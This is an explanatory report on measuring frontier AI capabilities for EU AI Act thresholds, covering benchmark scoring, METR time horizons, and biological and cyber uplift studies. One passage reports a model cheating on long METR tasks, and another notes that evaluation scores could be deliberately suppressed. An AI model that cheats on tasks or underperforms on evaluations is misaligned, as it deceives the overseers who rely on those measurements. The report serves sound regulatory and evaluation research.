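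Under the EU AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models on record. Because this standard is relative, a model can drop out of the class when its competitors improve, even if its own capabilities haven't changed. Yet the Act's preamble also says that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk, which concerns harm rather than relative capability.

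The latest update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that legislators amended the Act in 2026. They did not change the wording of Article 51, which mentions benchmarks without naming any, and the Commission can add benchmarks through delegated acts. The Commission's powers to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. In October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, defended the Act's ability to keep up with the technology and cited the advice of a scientific panel of 60 experts.

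### One score from several benchmarks

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), published by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, sets out a method for measuring high-impact capabilities with benchmarks. The proposal is outside advice that the Commission has not endorsed, but the Joint Research Centre (2025) expects its collection of such studies to inform policy under the Act.

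The regulator begins with a table of many models' scores on several benchmarks. For each benchmark i, it calculates the mean mᵢ and the standard deviation sᵢ across the models, and uses them to put every benchmark on a common scale. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so this combination serves as a rough measure of general ability. A model with raw scores xᵢ gets

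score = Σ wᵢ × (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

where the wᵢ are the weights from the analysis. Finally, the regulator chooses a reference model that it considers to be on the borderline, and that model's score becomes the cutoff.

Hobbhahn and colleagues demonstrated this with 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (difficult science), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics) and HumanEval (coding). With the constants combined, the formula is

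score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

Hobbhahn and colleagues took GPT-4o as an arbitrary reference. Its score is 0.99, and nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reach it. By July 2025, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic choice. Their table doesn't include either, but if the cutoff were the score of o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two models would qualify. The choice of reference model therefore matters far more than the details of the weighting, and they leave that choice to the enforcement authority.

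### How a verdict can change when the model doesn't

The weights depend on which models are in the table. In an invented example with two benchmarks, the regulator uses models A to E in February. In August it drops the two weakest and adds two new ones. D is the reference model throughout, and X is the model to classify.

| Model | Science (%) | Coding (%) | February table | August table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
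| A | 25 | 30 | yes | no |
| B | 35 | 50 | yes | no |
| C | 40 | 60 | yes | yes |
| D (reference) | 45 | 70 | yes | yes |
| E | 55 | 90 | yes | yes |
| F | 70 | 94 | no | yes |
| G | 80 | 96 | no | yes |
| X (to classify) | 51 | 62 | no | no |

With two positively correlated benchmarks, principal component analysis always gives both standardized scores the same weight, so we can just add them. In February the science scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10, and the coding scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 20. D gets 5/10 + 10/20 = 1.0. X gets 11/10 + 2/20 = 1.2, so it is above the cutoff.

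In August the means are 58 and 82, and the standard deviations are about 15.0 and 14.4. D now gets about −1.70 and X about −1.86, so X is below the cutoff. Neither model's raw results have changed. A point in coding used to count half as much as a point in science but now counts slightly more. This lowers X relative to D because X is better at science and worse at coding.

The coding benchmark gained weight because the best models' scores bunch near 100%, which reduces the standard deviation. If the regulator kept only E, F and G, one coding point would count about four times as much as one science point. The weight should fall instead, because small differences near the ceiling come mostly from noise or mislabelled questions. With three or more benchmarks, the analysis can partly correct for this by giving less weight to a benchmark whose scores no longer agree with the others.

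No weighting can recover information that a saturated benchmark has lost. If every strong model scores 96% because the remaining questions have faulty answers, that score is equally probable for a model just above the threshold and one far above it, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, but that could be too late. In their table, the three leading models scored 97%, 95% and 94% on HumanEval. With the normal ceiling of 100%, their rule would keep HumanEval, although they suspect it no longer separates the leading models. The regulator could lower the ceiling to allow for questions with faulty answers.

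### How robust the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how much their method's ranking of models changes when the data change. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to every score, which they consider a lot, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 if two rankings agree on every pair. Tau was 0.97, so about 9 of the 528 pairs of models swapped places. Removing 20 of the 33 models at random gave an average tau of 0.98.

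Verdicts at the cutoff can be unstable even when the ranking is stable. Mistral Large, the model just below GPT-4o, falls 0.05 short, and another 1.6 points on GPQA-diamond would close the gap. If the weights stay fixed, noise of the size tested gives Mistral Large about a 39% chance of finishing above GPT-4o. Removing models at random also leaves the mix of weak and strong models much the same, so it doesn't test what happens when stronger models replace weaker ones, as in the invented example.

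The table contains a more serious error. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues report this problem and call the table a proof of concept. But a provider who wanted to avoid the extra duties could deliberately produce the same result by giving the model too few tokens. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator specify exactly how to run each test. If the regulator then got a much higher score using the provider's stated method, the regulator's result would take precedence.

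The score can also conflict with the compute presumption. Llama 3.1 405B gets 0.52, well below GPT-4o. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an RTR estimate that training the Llama model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is well over the legal threshold. This conflict doesn't show which measure is better, because the cutoff was arbitrary and neither measure has been compared with a direct assessment of danger.

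Some researchers would abandon this type of scale. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that studies using factor analysis, a close relative of principal component analysis, disagree because the population of models keeps changing and the benchmarks cover too little. It also argues that reducing language models to between one and three abilities is inconsistent with describing their abilities as jagged. In the Centre's demonstration, the first component explains 69% of the variance, so the score omits a good deal of what distinguishes the models. Researchers could instead define the abilities in advance. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* does this for the related question of whether a model counts as general-purpose, by rating models in four cognitive domains. Such a scale should depend less on which other models exist, but the regulator would still have to link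 it to harm.

### A second trigger for harmful behaviour

A companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), proposes classifying models with a dual trigger, which combines a general capability score with safety benchmarks that test for particular harms. Vanschoren argues that high capability isn't the same as high risk, and that a model behind the frontier could still help someone carry out a cyberattack.

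To limit costs, every model would first take the cheap capability tests and some efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models above a capability threshold, and models intended for high-risk uses, would then take more demanding tests, such as those for cyberattacks and biological weapons. This order partly defeats the purpose of the second trigger, because a model below the threshold that is unusually strong in biology would be exempt from the test most likely to reveal that strength, unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use.

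Cost matters legally as well as practically. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (*Science*, 2026), Mougán, Morlock and colleagues explain that EU measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced. An evaluation requirement must therefore serve a legitimate aim with at least some effectiveness, have no equally effective but less restrictive alternative, and impose a burden that doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. They point out that regulators lack methods for deciding when requiring an evaluation is proportionate.

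The likelihood ratio could help with each part of this test. A benchmark with a ratio near 1 for every possible result is hard to call suitable, because no result would change the decision. If a cheap benchmark gives the same ratios as an expensive one, it isn't necessary to require the expensive one. Balance requires a comparison of consequences like the one between a false alarm and a miss.

### METR's time horizon

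Vanschoren lists METR's time horizon among the emerging tests for loss of control. It measures how long people take to do tasks that an AI model has a given chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, ranging from choosing the right file, which takes a few seconds, to software projects that take many hours.

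METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length t. It then runs an AI model on each task several times and fits a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t))).

The parameter h is the 50% time horizon, because the exponent is zero when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives

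80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β).

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes and a predicted chance of about 23% of completing an eight-hour task. This fivefold gap between horizons is typical: Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and would be sensitive to any broken tasks.

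A 50% success rate across a set of tasks can include some that the model always completes and others that it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This matters for misuse because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, an attacker who made five attempts at a task would succeed at least once 97% of the time. If only a third of the tasks work like that, and the rest are split evenly between certain success and certain failure, the figure is about 66%.

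### What the horizon leaves uncertain

The scale has the least data on long tasks, where regulators now need it most. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks, including 31 that it estimated would take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

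METR's chart stops with that model. METR's later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. A regulator with a threshold of 40 hours could place the model above or below it using the same runs. The right scoring depends on the question. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for finding out whether a model can do honest work on long tasks. Someone worried about loss of control should report the cheating separately, because it is evidence about the model's behavior that a time horizon doesn't capture.

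A model's time horizon also depends on which human workers it is compared with. In a small test on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a two-hour horizon measured against contractors would be about 7 to 24 minutes against maintainers. METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts who already know the project. A regulator concerned about attacks would have to decide whether to compare the model with an insider, a skilled outsider or a beginner.

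Equal steps on METR's chart also don't always represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data for 26 AI models using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty from which test-takers succeed at it. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, whereas this method allows the relationship to be estimated from the data.

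Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted held-out results better on all 12 measures, and much of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, their method and METR's gave nearly the same curves. But they warn that difficulty could have another flat or steep stretch among longer tasks, which a straight-line model could not detect.

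### From a position on a scale to evidence of danger

To turn a model's ten-hour time horizon into a likelihood ratio for a cyber capability threshold, a regulator needs to know which models are above the threshold. Neither METR's chart nor the Joint Research Centre's table records that. METR treats capability and risk as separate questions. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes risk assessment as work that grew out of its model evaluations and now includes reviews of particular models before release.

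The missing data would be a set of models that each have both a label, above or below the threshold, and a position on the scale. In an invented example, an institute has put 40 models through a full expert assessment of cyber ability and found 10 above the threshold. Eight of those 10 have horizons longer than eight hours, and so do 6 of the other 30. A horizon above eight hours then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a shorter one has a ratio of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If another model has a 5% prior probability of being above the threshold, a horizon above eight hours raises it to about 17% and a shorter one lowers it to about 1.3%.

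Release dates could make this link look stronger than it is. Newer models tend to have longer horizons and to be better at cyberattacks, so a table covering several years would show a clear association even if the horizon gave no information about cyber ability beyond what the release date gives. The institute should compare models released at about the same time. Even then, the link would apply only to cyber ability. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other fields to differ widely.

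How much a longer horizon matters for a risk threshold also depends on what limits attackers. It could raise the risk a lot if they are short of skilled labour, but much less if their main obstacle is getting access to their targets.

### Using the scales to decide whom to test

The case for using these scales is much stronger if a high score leads to another test. In the invented example, the ratio of 4 is below the 4.75 required in the earlier illustration before imposing an obligation to add safeguards. But if the only consequence is a full assessment, a false alarm means some expense and a few weeks' work.

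Suppose failing to assess a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as assessing a harmless one. The regulator should then order an assessment if the odds that the model is above the threshold exceed 1 to 50, or 0.02. A horizon above eight hours gives odds of 4/19, about 0.21, so the regulator should order the assessment. A shorter horizon gives odds of about 0.013, so the regulator could reasonably skip it.

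That screen would still miss two of the ten dangerous models. The regulator could lower the mark to four hours, but would then have to assess more harmless models. Even if all ten dangerous models exceeded the lower mark, the upper bound for zero failures in ten trials means the screen could still miss up to 26% of dangerous models. Until the set of assessed models is much larger, a low position shouldn't exempt a model from testing if there are other reasons for concern.

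The main advantage is that these benchmarks are cheap and quick to run, and developers run many of them anyway. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest running only a specified subset of any benchmark that costs more than about $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. By comparison, a time-horizon evaluation typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. Koessler and colleagues propose using training compute as a first filter, and a further reason to do so is that a provider can estimate it before the model exists.

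A regulator could order a full assessment whenever a model exceeds any of the three marks for compute, benchmark score or time horizon. This would catch more of the dangerous models than a single mark would, but probably fewer than three independent measures would, because these three tend to rise together and so tend to miss the same models. A small model trained mainly on biological data could fall below all three marks, so the regulator would have to test its biological abilities directly.

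## What a biological uplift trial says about a misuse threshold

A score on biology questions is only indirect evidence about misuse, because the harm that regulators worry about comes from a person doing something dangerous with a model's help. Anthropic's threshold for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, for example, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and deploy them (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). An uplift trial measures this kind of help by comparing people who are given a model with people who are given only the internet.

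Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it.

A U of 1 means the model makes no difference, and a U of 5 means people do five times as well with it. The ratio is closer to the regulated harm than a question-answering score is, because it also depends on the user, who has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the work. Vaccaro and colleagues would also test the model alone, to find out whether people add anything to its output or merely pass it on.

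### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

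For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on five tasks. Together, the tasks imitated making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

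Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that pooled all five tasks. It estimated an uplift of 1.42 on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence.)

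### What the result rules out

Hong and colleagues didn't convert these figures into likelihood ratios, and the conversion below is only a rough approximation. It assumes that the logarithm of U follows a normal curve whose central 95% runs from ln 0.74 to ln 2.62. The curve's centre is then 0.331, which corresponds to an uplift of about 1.39, and its standard deviation is (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74)/3.92, or about 0.323. The likelihood ratio for no uplift over an uplift of U is the curve's height at ln 1 divided by its height at ln U.

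Treating the posterior distribution as a likelihood isn't strictly correct, because the posterior already includes the prior that Hong and colleagues used. If that prior was three times as high at no uplift as at fivefold uplift, the likelihood ratio between them comes out three times too large. The counts for the main outcome provide a check that needs no prior. For each value of U, one finds the control group's success rate that makes the observed 4 of 77 and 5 of 76 most probable, then compares the resulting probabilities across values of U.

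| No uplift compared with | Ratio from the pooled estimate | Ratio from the main outcome's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold uplift | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 2.8-fold uplift | 6 | 6 |
| Fivefold uplift | about 1,500 | 39 |

Under both methods, the trial barely distinguishes no uplift from a doubling but is strong evidence against a fivefold increase. The strength of that evidence differs considerably between the two methods. The figure of 1,500 comes from a point about four standard deviations from the centre, so it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. The pooled estimate also includes a task on which fivefold uplift was impossible, because 55.3% of the control group managed to grow the cells and even a 100% success rate would have been only a 1.8-fold increase. For a claim about completing the core sequence, 39 is the safer figure.

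Suppose a regulator starts with even odds between no uplift and the level of uplift that would justify safeguards. If that level is fivefold, the probability that the models reach it is about 2.5% using the count-based ratio. If it is twofold, the probability is 28% using the counts and 47% using the pooled estimate. A regulator who acts above 20%, as in the earlier illustration, would lift the safeguards if the level were fivefold but keep them if it were twofold.

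A reader told only that the difference was "not significant" would learn much less. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A non-significant result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely with no effect as with doubled odds, and about 3.6 times as likely with no effect as with tripled odds.

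### Planning for the smallest effect that matters

The trial had little statistical power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, had predicted 12% and 27%.

Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to plan uplift studies around the smallest effect of safety concern, such as a fivefold uplift (U ≥ 5). A study should have at least a 95% chance of detecting that effect, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Hong and colleagues' trial was large enough by this standard. With a 6.6% success rate in the control group, a fivefold uplift would mean about 25 successes among the 77 people with access to models, which a trial of this size would almost certainly detect. To have a 95% chance of detecting a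 twofold uplift from the same rate, the trial would have needed about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as it had.

For the same reason, they advise against strict multiple-testing corrections, which can hide real risks, and ask researchers to publish both corrected and uncorrected p-values. Whether the p-values are corrected would affect how a regulator interprets the cell-growing task. Among participants who attended nearly all sessions, the advantage for people with models had a p-value of 0.025. That is above the 0.0125 cutoff set by a Bonferroni correction for the four individual tasks tested as secondary outcomes. Hong and colleagues made no correction because they regarded each task as a separate skill.

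Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant difference run an equivalence test before anyone claims safety. Like Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for an absent capability, this test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims safety. The researcher sets an upper and a lower limit in advance, then tests two hypotheses: that the true effect is at or above the upper limit, and that it is at or below the lower limit. Rejecting both shows that the effect lies between the limits.

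A regulator concerned only with danger needs just the test of the upper limit. At a 5% error rate, a trial passes if the upper end of its 90% confidence interval is below that limit. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the upper end is 2.62 for the 95% interval and roughly 2.2 for the 90% interval, so the trial passes with a limit of five and fails with a limit of two. The regulator has to set the limit before seeing the data, or a developer could choose one that its study meets.

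A ratio is also unreliable when success is rare. If the true success rate without a model is 6.6%, a control group of ten people will have no successes about half the time, and U is then infinite or undefined. Vaccaro and colleagues interpret an infinite U as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. That makes sense if people cannot do the task unaided, but in a small trial an infinite U could easily be due to chance.

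### How Anthropic set and applied a cutoff

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) reports a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

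The control group scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for the group using Sonnet 4 and 63% for the group using Opus 4. Anthropic reported uplifts of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Opus 4 was therefore below the lower cutoff, in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered its result too close to the cutoff to rule out the need for ASL-3. It released the model with the stricter safeguards as a precaution and, in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025), reserved the right to remove them if later evidence showed the model was below the threshold.

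This caution was reasonable given how few people took part. If the control group had scored 22.5% instead of 25%, the uplift for Opus 4 would have been 2.8. Anthropic reported the control and Opus 4 scores with a range of plus or minus 13 points each. If those ranges are standard deviations among about nine people per group, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from roughly 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, the interval is much wider.

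No model could have reached the upper cutoff, an uplift of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect plan would be an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have met it either, because the largest possible gain was 75. A fivefold cutoff makes sense for real attacks, where almost nobody succeeds unaided, but not for a graded plan on which novices already get a quarter of the marks. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker proxies than real-world scenarios and said it used a similar cutoff to be conservative. In practice, therefore, only the lower cutoff could affect the decision.

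The measured uplift also depended on the grading rubric. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift of 2.1 for an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic's original report. After Deloitte updated the rubric, the figure for the same model was 1.53. That drop is larger than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 under the new rubric.

### The thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 system cards

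By 2026 Anthropic was dividing chemical and biological risk into two levels, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. It kept running uplift trials. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) includes a trial in creative biology, and the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes one on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic biological scenario.

*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under a revised policy. The policy puts less weight on results that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk, so the trials now have a different role in the decision. The summary also reports that the virology protocols people wrote with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and that nobody produced a complete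 protocol. A regulator's conclusion would depend on the measure used. Critical failures fell by about a third, but if a single one is enough to stop an attacker, there were no successes with either model.

Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2 in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 had also reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but noted its uncertainty.

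Anthropic can treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities and apply safeguards without proving that it has crossed the threshold. The harder decision is now about CB-2, for which outsiders have no likelihood ratio to examine. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) finds that Anthropic's conclusion for that model depends mostly on human red-teaming. The testers found that the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. Turning those failures into a likelihood ratio would again require a positive control.

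### Do written tests predict laboratory results?

Models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial helped novices much more on written tasks than in that trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of computer-based problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts without models scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores.

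Zhang and colleagues describe the overall effect as 4.16 times greater accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, an uplift of roughly 3.4 times. If a regulator set a cutoff of four, the odds ratio would exceed it and the uplift would not. The gap between the two measures is wider when people often succeed without help. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol. That is an uplift of 3.4 times if 10% could do it without the model, but only 1.6 times if half could.

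The gap between 3.4 on written problems and 1.4 in the laboratory suggests that written results overstate practical help to novices. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different people and tasks, and ten people completed most of Zhang and colleagues' question-and-answer work. But participants' experiences in the laboratory may partly explain the gap. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong sequences and supplies for assembling DNA, and novices may not have been able to recognize the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video conveys manual technique better than text does.

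Poor use of the models may also explain part of it. In the laboratory study, 40% of participants with models never uploaded an image, though those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did with them. A practised user might therefore get more out of the same model than the participants in either study did.

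Vaccaro and colleagues hope to use a regression to predict uplift from benchmark scores, so that developers would need a human trial only when the predicted uplift passed a set level. There is far too little data for that, and some of it is discouraging. In Anthropic's 2025 results, Sonnet 4 did worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the same practical virology test but had slightly higher uplift. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat experts on 17 and Sonnet 3.7 on 18, while the three models' uplifts ranged from 1.53 to 2.53. All three exceeded the expert average on the virology test, so using that average as a threshold could not have separated the models with high uplift from those with low uplift.

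Better reporting would at least let outsiders collect the data for such a regression. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, developed with 23 experts. Among other things, developers would state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how uncertain the scores are, and how they recruited any human comparison group. They would also state what evidence would disprove their conclusions and whether they had registered those conditions beforehand. The standard assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could meet every requirement with a cutoff that no model can reach, but readers would have the figures to notice.

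### The people, models and steps outside the trial

CSIS points out that the same model can pose very different risks in the hands of a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organization and a state. An uplift ratio measured on one group doesn't apply to the others, and a lower ratio can accompany a larger increase in risk. Suppose a model raises novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and a trained team's from 20% to 30%. The novices' uplift ratio is 5 and the team's is 1.5, but the team's chance rises by 10 percentage points and the novices' by only 0.4. To compare the two risks, a regulator also needs to know how many novices and how many trained teams might try.

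Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect, but they could check this only for the task of growing cells, and all their participants were near-beginners. Their result is therefore evidence about a threshold like CB-1, which concerns people who lack the skills. It has little bearing on whether a model helps a well-resourced team create something new.

The choice of control group matters in the same way. Both studies denied their control groups AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, so they measured the total effect of having models. A regulator deciding about one new model may care more about what it adds to models people can already use. To measure that, the control group should have access to those older models.

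Participants also attempted separate tasks in an equipped laboratory, so they didn't have to obtain materials, set up the facilities or combine the steps into one project. Multiplying an uplift of 1.42 across a five-step pathway gives about 5.8, but this assumes that the steps are independent and that the model helps equally with all of them. For the three core tasks together, the same multiplication gives about 2.9, while Hong and colleagues' pooled model estimated 1.32. Any step that the model can't help with, such as obtaining a restricted material, also keeps the final chance of success low however high the ratio is.

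Newer models weaken the evidence most. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a 2026 model gives novices a fivefold uplift, and thinks that if it does, there is a 20% chance that the mid-2025 models already did and an 80% chance that they gave none. Suppose also that if the new model gives no uplift, the old ones gave none. The ratio of 39 against fivefold uplift in the old models then becomes

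1 / (0.2/39 + 0.8) ≈ 1.24

against fivefold uplift in the new one. Recruiting ten times as many people to use the old models could not raise this above 1.25. To learn more about the new model, the regulator would need a trial of that model, or good evidence that it helps novices about as much as the old ones did.

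## From a cyber benchmark to a probability of harm

Researchers can't study serious cyberattacks with an uplift trial, because they can't ask one group of state hackers to spy on a ministry with a model's help and another group to do it without. Analysts therefore use expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining experts' numerical estimates. The experts see which benchmark tasks a model can solve and estimate how often attackers using that model would succeed. A risk model combines their estimates with figures for the number of attacks and the damage per attack, and a regulator can compare the result with a risk threshold.

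### Experts' estimates for one step of an attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a single step. In its scenario, a cybercrime group uses targeted phishing emails to get into a large company's systems, installs malware, and then steals data or demands a ransom. The experts estimated only the probability that the group successfully develops and deploys the malware, assuming the phishing has worked and the group has full access to a model. Professional forecasters had earlier put this probability at 25% if the group had no model.

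The evidence came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking-competition tasks that records how long the fastest human team took on each one. Murray and colleagues chose five tasks whose fastest times ranged from 7 minutes to 5.5 hours. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve. They had 15 minutes to read a description, write down an estimate, discuss the others' estimates in a small group and revise their own. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings, and the experts did not have to agree.

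Of twenty experts invited, nine took part. Two left halfway through, and Murray and colleagues excluded two others who had misread the question, so the estimates for the three hardest tasks come from five people. They worked in two groups, whose final answers were far apart:

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model solves | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
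| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

According to the published summary, models available at the time raised the probability from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. No expert's final estimate for the hardest task was between those last two figures. Group A thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to work in a messy environment, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model.

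The agreement within each group is weaker evidence than it looks, because the members had heard each other's arguments. One person in group B went from 75% to 30% on the easiest task after the discussion. The five answers for the hardest task may amount to little more than two independent opinions.

The disagreement also grows when we measure how much harm the model adds. For the hardest task, group A's average estimate is about 72% and group B's is 38%, a ratio of 1.9. Subtracting the 25% baseline leaves increases of 47 and 13 percentage points, a ratio of 3.6. Suppose attacks like this cause $1 billion of damage a year without AI and nothing changes except the malware step. Group A's estimate then implies $1.9 billion of added damage a year, and group B's implies $0.5 billion. A regulator that limits added damage to $1 billion a year would restrict the model if it used group A's estimate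 but allow its release if it used group B's.

Murray and colleagues also cautioned that some experts felt pressure to raise their estimates as the tasks got harder. Several wanted to know how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a task reliably or only once. They made different assumptions about these when they answered. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more competition tasks would not help, and that researchers need tests closer to the harm, such as uplift trials.

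### From one step to nine attack scenarios

Later that year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine complete scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per successful attack.

To succeed, an attacker must complete every step, so the probability of success is a product:

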